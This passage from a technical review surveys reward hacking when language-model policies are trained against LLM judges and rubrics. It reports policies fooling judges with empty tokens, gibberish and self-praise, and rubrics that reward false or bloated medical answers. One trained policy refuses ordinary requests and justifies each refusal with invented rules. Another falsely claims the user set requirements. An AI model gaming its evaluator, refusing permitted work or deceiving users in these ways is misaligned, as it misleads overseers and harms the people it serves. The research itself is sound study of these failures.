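They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO against several graders. The table gives the score of each run's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). The two mathematics columns show averages over six benchmarks, for policies trained on different sets of questions. The science column shows GPQA-Diamond scores for policies trained on general science questions.

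| Grader in training | Mathematics (DeepScaleR) | Mathematics (Skywork-OR1) | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Checker | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Checker, then untrained judge | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Checker, then fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Checker, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the untrained one, but training with it produced a worse policy. On two of the three sets of questions, that policy also did worse than one trained with the checker alone. These results come from the best checkpoints, so they exclude the worst failures. In the DeepScaleR run, the reward from the fine-tuned judge jumped after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or long runs of gibberish, and the judge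 accepted both. On the science questions, the judge's scores diverged from GPT-4o's after only about 200 steps.

Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Huang and colleagues saw no hacking in any of the three runs that used General-verifier, another fine-tuned judge of the same size, built by a different team.

Huang and colleagues also tested the judges directly, with 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 questions. The fine-tuned judge accepted meaningless symbols 29.5% of the time and the untrained version 23.6%, yet the policy never exploited the untrained one. They suggest that the policy was too weak to do so, but the same policy exploited the fine-tuned judge, so luck may be a better explanation. A policy rarely answers a mathematics question with a lone symbol, so it might never try one during a run, and a second run with the untrained judge could have ended differently. General-verifier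 accepted gibberish more often than the fine-tuned judge (18.1% against 10.6%), so the direct tests did not predict which judge the policy would exploit.

The most resistant judges were from the xVerify family, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning first. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of each main kind of worthless answer. When it graded a training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives a bad answer more chances to influence the judge. For example, an answer can begin with a claim that it is correct, which the judge may repeat in its reasoning and then accept. But xVerify only has to compare a response with a reference answer, and a judge that must find the mistakes in an essay by itself probably needs to reason.

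Going back to checkers is not always an option either. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained policies with both checkers and judges and found that a strong judge matters most when answers are hard to check.

### Rewards for an empty answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that used a much larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and collapsed. The judge read the question, the reference answer and the response, and answered yes or no. During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. By the end, the policy wrote only a stock phrase that would normally introduce a solution, and the judge kept answering yes.

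A phrase like this earns a reward on nearly every question, including those the policy can't solve. Su and colleagues trained policies against the same judge and the policies became more accurate, so the collapse was not inevitable with this judge.

Zhao and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by giving a range of judges ten responses with no content: a blank space, single punctuation marks, and short opening phrases in four languages. They paired each response with questions from five test sets, three of them in mathematics. They instructed the general-purpose judges to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The table shows how often each judge answered yes, on average and for the combination of response and test set with the highest rate.

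| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-verifier, 1.5B | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Su and colleagues' judge, 7B | 1.1% | 11.5% |

The newest of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, so the rates may not apply to the judges that developers use now. But they show that a judge that does well on an ordinary accuracy test can still accept empty responses. On normal responses, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with human graders better than the 7-billion-parameter one did (kappa of 0.88 against 0.80), but it accepted empty responses about five times as often.

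Su and colleagues trained their small judge to imitate the verdicts of the same 72-billion-parameter model, but the small judge showed very little of the larger model's weakness. Zhao and colleagues reduced the rate further, to almost zero, by adding empty answers to the training data.

### When a larger judge is easier to fool

Across the Qwen2.5 family, the rate of false acceptances varied unevenly with model size. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty responses, but its verdicts on normal ones barely agreed with GPT-4o's (kappa of 0.10). The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

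Huang and colleagues found that larger judges were mostly harder to fool. The same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted an average of 1.2% of worthless answers in their tests, compared with 66.8% in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The two studies used different worthless answers, but the difference in prompts may matter more. Zhao and colleagues showed the judge the question and let it answer only yes or no. In the prompt they describe for untrained judges, Huang and colleagues leave out the question and instruct the judge to reject nonsense.

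When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, the large model's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Perhaps a capable judge given the question solves it, compares its own answer with the reference, and outputs yes when they match, largely without checking the response. A weaker judge can't solve the question, so it has to compare the response with the reference.

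Leaving out the question is much less useful for open-ended tasks. On NaturalReasoning, a set of questions from many fields, it lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge also can't tell whether medical advice is appropriate without knowing what the patient asked. Letting the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the large model's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

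### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

Judge errors are hard to spot when the policy writes full, sensible-looking answers and the judge credits them with a little more than they contain. They are much easier to spot when the policy answers every question with just a colon, because a developer will notice that after reading a few responses.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubrics on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policies' answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used as rewards. On answers from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the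 panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

During training, they compared the policy's answers at checkpoints 25 steps apart. Their exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N

Here w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three reference judges mark it as unmet. Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three reference judges mark only the one with a weight of 3 as unmet. The exploitation rate is 3/(5 + 3 + 2), or 30%. If one reference judge had marked that criterion as met, the rate would be zero.

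| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things that no reference judge found in the answers. The training reward kept rising almost to the last checkpoint, but the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

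The rate can rise because the policy earns more false credit or because it earns less real credit, so a rise doesn't by itself show that the policy is getting better at fooling the judge. Either way, a growing share of what training reinforces is worthless. With the weak judge, the rate for more capable policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave their answers higher marks overall.

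These figures depend on the panel being right. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, using an agreement score that has a maximum of 100 and weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both, within the panel's range. Some of the 15–28% in the runs with the strong judge could therefore be mistakes by the panel, although requiring all three members to agree makes that less likely. This requirement also excludes any false credit that at least one member also gives, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

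### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. They had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each and sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. For the patient with chest pain, the mistakes might look like this:

- The judge gives full credit for part of a requirement (36% of cases). A criterion requires the reply to tell the patient to call an ambulance and to stop driving. The reply mentions only the ambulance.
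- The judge fills in something the reply leaves unsaid (35%). A criterion requires the reply to state that the pain could be a heart attack. The reply just tells the patient to treat it as an emergency, and the judge infers the rest.
- The judge accepts something on roughly the same topic (29%). A criterion requires the reply to ask whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw. The reply asks whether the pain is sharp or dull.

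The judge's instructions were to mark a criterion as unmet if any part was missing, yet giving credit for partly met criteria was the most common type of mistake. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but each type made up nearly the same share of the mistakes for both judges, and these shares barely changed during training.

All three mistakes let a policy earn marks for mentioning a subject without addressing it properly. A judge can also overlook a fault. In the earlier example, answer B would score 14/14 if the judge missed its false claim.

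Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench and GPT-4.1 graded the answers, so neither the training judges nor the panel was involved in the scoring. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4% before training to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25%, but their scores give 19%) and still finished above where it started. With the strong judge, the policy reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450. Each setting was run only once, so a difference of a point or two could be chance.

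### Planting a bias in the judge

To see when a policy starts to exploit a bias, Wang and colleagues add a known one to the reward:

J_biased = J_unbiased + α × b

A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, scores the answer against the rubric to give J_unbiased. The same model, with different instructions, checks for one chosen feature and sets b to 1 if the answer has it and to 0 otherwise. α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the total, while Wang and colleagues track the two parts separately. The rubric score stands in for true quality, although the judge that produces it must have its own biases.

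They tested four features: particular words, a warm or polite closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. They planted each one separately in HealthBench and in VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They counted hacking as starting at the step where the average bonus passed a threshold and the feature appeared in a sizeable share of the highest-scoring answers. Because the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations and used the most common result.

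| Tasks | Planted bias | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Closing phrase | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Fixed layout | did not appear | not given |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
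| VerInstruct | Closing phrase | did not appear | not given |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good answers and in other answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. If 5% of good answers and 9% of the others contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.05/0.95) / (0.09/0.91), or about 0.53. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both groups.

In each set of tasks, the policy exploited a bias sooner when the favored feature had a higher odds ratio. If a feature often accompanies good answers, the policy uses it more as it learns to write good answers, and so earns the bonus more often. If the feature mostly appears in poor answers, their low rubric scores offset part of the bonus. For example, a self-praising answer that scores 0.3 on the rubric gets a total of 0.8 with the bonus, the same as a plain answer that scores 0.8 on the rubric.

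The pattern holds less well across the two sets of tasks. Particular words had a higher ratio in VerInstruct than in HealthBench, but the policy took longer to exploit them there. With only six cases, it is hard to rule out that the policy simply found common features before rare ones. Wang and colleagues think that longer training might have led it to exploit the other two biases.

Once hacking began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The fixed layout in VerInstruct was the exception. When Wang and colleagues prompted the untrained policy to use each feature, it produced the layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others. A bias is harder to exploit if the policy has trouble producing the feature the judge rewards, and that protection would probably weaken with a more capable policy.

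A bonus of 0.5 is large, and real biases are probably smaller. Wang and colleagues repeated some of the runs with α set to 0.3 and 1.0. A larger bonus made hacking start earlier, but the policy still took longer to find the biases with lower odds ratios. The team also used the known starting points to test an agent that searches training logs for signs of hacking.

The planted biases also reduced performance on separate tests. IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions.

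| Planted bias | HealthBench, after training on HealthBench | IFBench, after training on VerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| None | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Particular words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Closing phrase | 43.2 | no hacking |
| Fixed layout | no hacking | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

All three hacked policies trained on VerInstruct ended up worse at following instructions than the untrained model. On HealthBench, only the self-praising policy fell below its starting point. The other two improved, but only by a small fraction of what they would have gained from training without a planted bias.

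The damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers. The self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and well above the 8.5 of the policy trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge rewards some of the same habits. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard alone would have chosen the self-praising policy.

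## When the rubric leaves out what matters

If a rubric has no criterion that covers an answer's fault, that answer can beat a better one even when the judge applies every criterion correctly. This is called a rubric gap. For example, without its criterion against false claims, the chest-pain rubric gives answer A a score of 0.7 and answer B, which makes a false claim, a score of 1.0.

### The same answers, judged with and without the rubric

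Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such gaps in the medical run with their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. For 500 prompts, the same three reference judges compared the untrained policy's answer with the answer from the end of training, both with the rubric and, separately, without it. They preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

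The verdicts with and without the rubric often conflicted on the same prompt. On 432 prompts, a majority of the reference judges picked a winner in both conditions. On 304 of these (70%), the majority chose the trained policy when they saw the rubric and the untrained policy when they didn't. The training judge took no part in these comparisons, so its errors can't explain these reversals.

The judges without a rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

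| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The gap was smaller in science, where the policy trained with the strong judge won 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained policy when GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric.

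### What the rubrics rewarded

To find the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, compared with 8.6% for criteria against faults, such as medically incorrect statements.

After training, the answers met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the criteria for avoiding faults, down from 51.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can earn those points by telling the patient to see a doctor, which fits nearly every medical prompt.

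Nearly half of the weight was on specific assertions, so the policy had to get those facts right. But criteria that check the whole answer for errors had only 3.6% of the weight. On an average rubric, false claims that no other criterion covers could lower an answer's reward by at most 0.036, however many there were. The untrained policy's answers met the whole-answer criteria only about 36% of the time, so more false claims could barely lower the reward of most of them. Each prompt had about 26 criteria, so if the weights were equal, a new paragraph that met one more criterion would add about 0.038 to the reward.

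### Longer answers with more false claims

Over the run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers contained more factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from eight points in training, so that differences in prompt difficulty would not distort the result. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more claims (0.44) and to make more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01).

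The policy therefore seems to have made more claims without becoming more careless with each one. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 15 claims contains 1.5 false ones on average, and an answer with 40 contains four. A patient who reads the longer answer still gets more false advice.

Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these correlations do not prove that the rubrics' balance caused the longer answers or the errors. They also compared the two policies on HealthBench prompts, where the judges' overall score without a rubric fell by only 0.24. They consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of the weight to faults. But the policy was not trained on those rubrics, and these judges were not given them, so their balance can't explain the smaller drop. Length might explain it, since answers to HealthBench prompts grew to only 3,444 characters.

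### Judges without a rubric have tastes too

A judge without a rubric still follows instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues instructed theirs to score conciseness and relevance separately, and both scores penalise extra material. The score for factual correctness depends on the number of errors. One or two minor errors earn a 5 and three or four earn a 3, so a longer answer loses marks even if its error rate stays the same. The instructions also tell the judge to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That is reasonable for medical advice, but the answer it penalises closely resembles what the policy produced after training.

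The wording of such instructions can change the result completely. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same model on the same medical prompts with a different training judge, and reused the instructions for the comparison. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy over the untrained one only 3.1% of the time. (The trained policy's answers averaged 9,195 characters, close to the training limit of 2,000 tokens. If the test had the same limit, some may have stopped mid-sentence.)

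Ryu and colleagues judged several of their other policies again with different instructions. One policy, whose answers were nearly three times as long as the untrained model's, went from winning 20.7% of comparisons to 88.6%. They left the standard rubric policy out of this second test, so it isn't clear whether its 3.1% would have changed.

The result can also depend on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares trained and untrained policies using two judges that see no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained policy in most of the pairs they could decide (66% and 94%). In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%.

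Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting once, so chance could have affected the size of their result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports three runs per setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy, and the reversal in medicine appeared in every run. On average, the HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the response should not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

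A language model applied the physicians' criteria, and none of these studies reports ratings of the answers by doctors or patients. I would most like to see doctors compare the same pairs without knowing which policy wrote which answer. If they agreed with the judges that had the rubric, the reversal would mostly reflect the other judges favoring shorter answers. If they preferred the untrained policy, the rubrics would be missing something important. Experts preferred the rubric-trained model's research plans, but that study capped the plans' length, which limits how many points a policy can earn by adding material.

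### Missing criteria, or the way the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a different explanation for the reversal. A rubric adds up points, so an answer can miss the most important decision and recover the lost points on several minor items.

In one experiment, researchers measured this incentive before any training by editing the policy's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so larger changes are unlikely to be noise.

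| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Remove the most important recommendation | −0.9 |

The unnecessary test is a gap in the rubric, because no criterion forbids it. The missing recommendation looks more like a problem with how the points are added up, since an answer can omit its most important part and still get nearly all of the reward.

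When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave points only if an answer met every criterion in a group, the final score on the physicians' criteria was 34.9 instead of 26.0, recovering about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter raised the score only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the loss. Missing criteria could explain some of the remaining two-thirds.

Ryu and colleagues tested the missing-criteria explanation more directly. Increasing the weight of the criteria that penalize faults raised the trained policy's win rate from 3.1% to only 8.5%. Adding two general criteria, one against unnecessary material and one against false claims, raised it to just 4.3%.

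These results seem to count against the explanation, but a yes-or-no criterion for a whole answer may be too coarse to train on. One false claim is enough to make a long answer fail, and if all sixteen answers in a group fail, the criterion gives GRPO no training signal. When Ryu and colleagues instead rewarded the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, alongside the rubric score, the win rate rose to 68.0%. Faults therefore seem to matter a great deal if the reward measures how many there are.

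Researchers could separate the two explanations by training policies with and without sentence-level checks for faults, and with points either added up or grouped. Each of the four combinations would need several runs, with the same human raters across all four.

### Rubrics that reward a false answer

Besides failing to penalise a fault, a rubric can require one. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 169 tasks that have no honest answer of the kind requested. Each task comes with a small set of documents, which are the only evidence allowed, and a certificate that lists what an honest answer must say and must not claim.

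One task asks for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage with no hedging. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence on hospital patients, so an honest answer explains that they don't support any percentage. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer that gave 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

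To test how well a model writes rubrics, Qin and colleagues give it the task and the documents but not the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest one, and Opus 5 checks the designed answer against the certificate. The rubric fails if the designed answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

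Rubrics written by Opus 5 failed 8% of the time on 150 tasks, the lowest rate among eleven models. Those by three versions of GPT-5.6 failed 10–11% of the time, and those by GPT-5.4-mini failed most often, at 26%. On 45 hard tasks, which Qin and colleagues chose because at least two of three models had already failed them, the failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Asking for rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rates for the three models tested, but their rubrics still failed on 22–49% of the hard tasks.

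Rubrics made directly from the certificates never failed on the hard tasks. This shows better rubrics are possible, although the final check used the same certificates. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers failed 64% of the time, and seven of the eleven models did worse. Qin and colleagues suggest that the attacker may learn from a specific criterion exactly which false claim to make.

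The failure rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. On the hard tasks, with the same rubrics, answers and scores, the failure rate was 33% when Opus 5 did the final check, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with a version of GPT-5.6.

The attacker also has the advantage of reading the rubric, which a policy in training never does. In a smaller test on 18 of the hard tasks, a model wrote five answers to each without seeing the rubric. The highest-scoring answer was honest on thirteen tasks, and on the other five the model wrote no honest answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer therefore gave fewer dishonest answers than choosing at random (28% against 44%). A policy in a long training run falls somewhere between the attacker and this model, because it can't read the rubric but gets thousands of scored attempts.

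### Why faults are harder to list than merits

A doctor can write down most of what a good reply about chest pain should contain before seeing any replies. But there are practically endless ways to get it wrong, because every true statement has many false versions, and which of them matter depends on what the policy writes. Strong sample answers show a rubric writer plenty of merits but few of the faults a policy will develop later in training.

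The usual advice, to write criteria that a judge can check without expert knowledge, also favors criteria about what an answer includes over criteria about its faults. A judge can find a recommended dose in one line, but to confirm that an answer contains no false claims, it has to read the whole answer and have the medical knowledge to assess it. If developers keep only the criteria that judges mark consistently, they will tend to drop the ones about faults.

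Reviewing the rubric may not reveal the problem either. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe nine ways a rubric can fail. They planted 720 such failures in clean rubrics and asked a frontier model to name the failure. It was right 56.7% of the time.

### Which tasks suffer least

Gaps do less harm when the likely faults are few and easy to name. Qin and colleagues break down the failure rates of three Claude models by what makes the task impossible, with 25 tasks of each kind:

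| Obstacle | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | 52% | 60% | 60% |
| Sources that conflict | 16% | 24% | 24% |
| A list that nobody could complete | 0% | 16% | 12% |
| A claim with no source | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| Apparent support that other evidence undercuts | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| A false premise | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A rubric writer can see when the documents contradict the question's premise and write a criterion to address the contradiction, but when there is too little evidence, the writer has to notice that something is missing.

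In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores for how appropriate the answers were rose by 16.0 points in creative writing after standard rubric training, but fell by 28.9 in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. Both judges that graded without a rubric also preferred the trained writing policy almost every time. The paper does not establish why, but suggests that a writing policy may work new material into the piece instead of adding it at the end. It may also help that invented detail is rarely a fault in a story.

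It is less certain that rubric training is safe for questions that call for a broad answer. Ryu and colleagues tested their science policy on ResearchQA, which has questions drawn from survey articles in 75 fields. Standard rubric training raised the share of rubric points from 48.3% to 64.4%, but GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, chose the trained policy only 16.1% of the time.

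## Whether a stronger judge is enough

If a policy learns to exploit its judge's mistakes, an obvious remedy is to use a judge that makes fewer of them, such as a larger model or one that reasons at length before giving a score. For example, a judge that works step by step through a reply about chest pain might notice that the reply mentions an ambulance but doesn't say when to call one.

Several results support this hope. In rubric training, a strong judge gave much less false credit than a weak one. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) compares judges with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and finds that the larger ones rely less on superficial cues when they give their verdicts as text. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) weakened a judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. During training, its verdicts were much less reliable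 than the standard judge's. The exception is mathematics with reference answers, where Huang and colleagues found that judges without written reasoning were the hardest to fool.

### Training against a judge that reasons

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) tested the idea in long training runs on general requests, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. (They are not the team that built DeepSeek-GRM.) Like Gao and colleagues, they treated one strong model's scores as the truth. This standard judge, GPT-OSS-120B at its highest reasoning effort, scored answers from 0 to 9 and produced about 164,000 training examples.

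They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges, which went up to 8 billion parameters because of the cost, first learned to imitate the standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

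Here ŝ is the judge's score and s is the standard judge's score. A score that differs from s by one gets a reward of 0.99, one that differs by nine gets 0, and an unreadable output gets −1. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their outputs properly, since 5–10% had been malformed.

Finally, Liu and colleagues trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against the judges for up to 1,200 steps. A full run took about five days on 32 GPUs, plus another 32 for the reasoning judge. The standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 separate prompts, but those scores never served as rewards. In early trials, policies had written answers meant to manipulate their judges, so the researchers told every judge to treat such answers as very poor.

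### Two ways to fail

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. The standard judge's scores for the same policies first rose and then fell, and by the end every policy showed severe reward hacking. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, as larger reward models had for Gao and colleagues. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall at any of the four strengths tested.

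Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also got nearly the maximum score from their own judge, but this time the standard judge's scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the standard judge's scores still fell eventually, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

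The late jump in scores occurred because the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests, justify each refusal with a made-up rule, and praise the refusal as correct. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its answers and found this strategy in all of them. They rewrote the standard judge's instructions to target the strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

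The slow rise before the jump may have been real improvement, so stopping the run at step 500 might have produced a useful policy. But the standard judge's scores would have given no reason to stop there.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, which has different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the 250 creative writing prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). On the 500 harder prompts, which use a stronger opponent, it won 39.1% of the time. The policies built on the two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so this result doesn't show that the trick would work on another developer's judge.

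### What made the standard judge approve

Liu and colleagues varied the judge's training to find out which part mattered. The table lists the judges by their agreement with the standard judge on 738 fixed examples, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column describes how the standard judge scored the resulting policies late in training.

| Training judge | Agreement | Standard judge's scores |
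|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | low |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | high |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 8B, reasoning at medium effort | 86.0 | in between |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | high |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | low |
| 8B, reasoning at low effort | 79.9 | low |

Judges with higher agreement didn't always produce policies that scored better. The judge with the highest agreement led to low scores, while the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to high scores despite agreeing less than the plain 14-billion-parameter judge.

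The judges without an imitation stage learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without training on the standard judge's reasoning. Policies trained against them earned high scores from them but not from the standard judge. Policies trained against an off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B, which reasoned but was not fine-tuned, also earned rapidly rising rewards from it, while their scores from the standard judge improved little.

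How much the judge reasoned also mattered. The judges wrote an average of 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium effort and 982 at high effort. Policies trained against the low-effort judge reached high rewards sooner and showed more severe reward hacking than those trained against the medium-effort judge.

Giving the judge rubrics did not replace reasoning. Rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B for each prompt raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning, but added only 1.9 points after it. When policies were trained against the fine-tuned judge with rubrics, their scores from the standard judge still fell.

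Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge may need supervision of its reasoning as well as its final scores. Their results could also arise because a judge that learns to reason like GPT-OSS-120B learns to accept the same bad arguments, so a policy that fools the small judge also fools the large one. The experiment can't show how much each explanation contributes, because GPT-OSS-120B was used both to teach the small judge and to evaluate the policy.

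Pairwise judging gave the same split between judges with and without reasoning. Each answer's reward was the share of the policy's other answers to the same prompt that it beat. An 8-billion-parameter judge chose the same answer as the standard judge 94.8% of the time with reasoning and 90.0% without, but only the reasoning judge produced a policy that the standard judge rated highly. That policy, again built on Llama, had a win rate of 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its harder prompts, where o3 had 86.8%. It also relied on deception, such as falsely claiming that the user had set requirements that its own answer met. Pairwise training took about six times as long as training on separately scored answers, and here it produced an exploit that worked on more kinds of prompt.

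### Why accuracy on fixed answers predicts so little

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found that a reward model's accuracy correlates only weakly with the quality of the trained policy, and that equally accurate reward models can produce different policies. One cause, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, while in training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its benchmark predicts results well for best-of-n selection, where the policy doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family.

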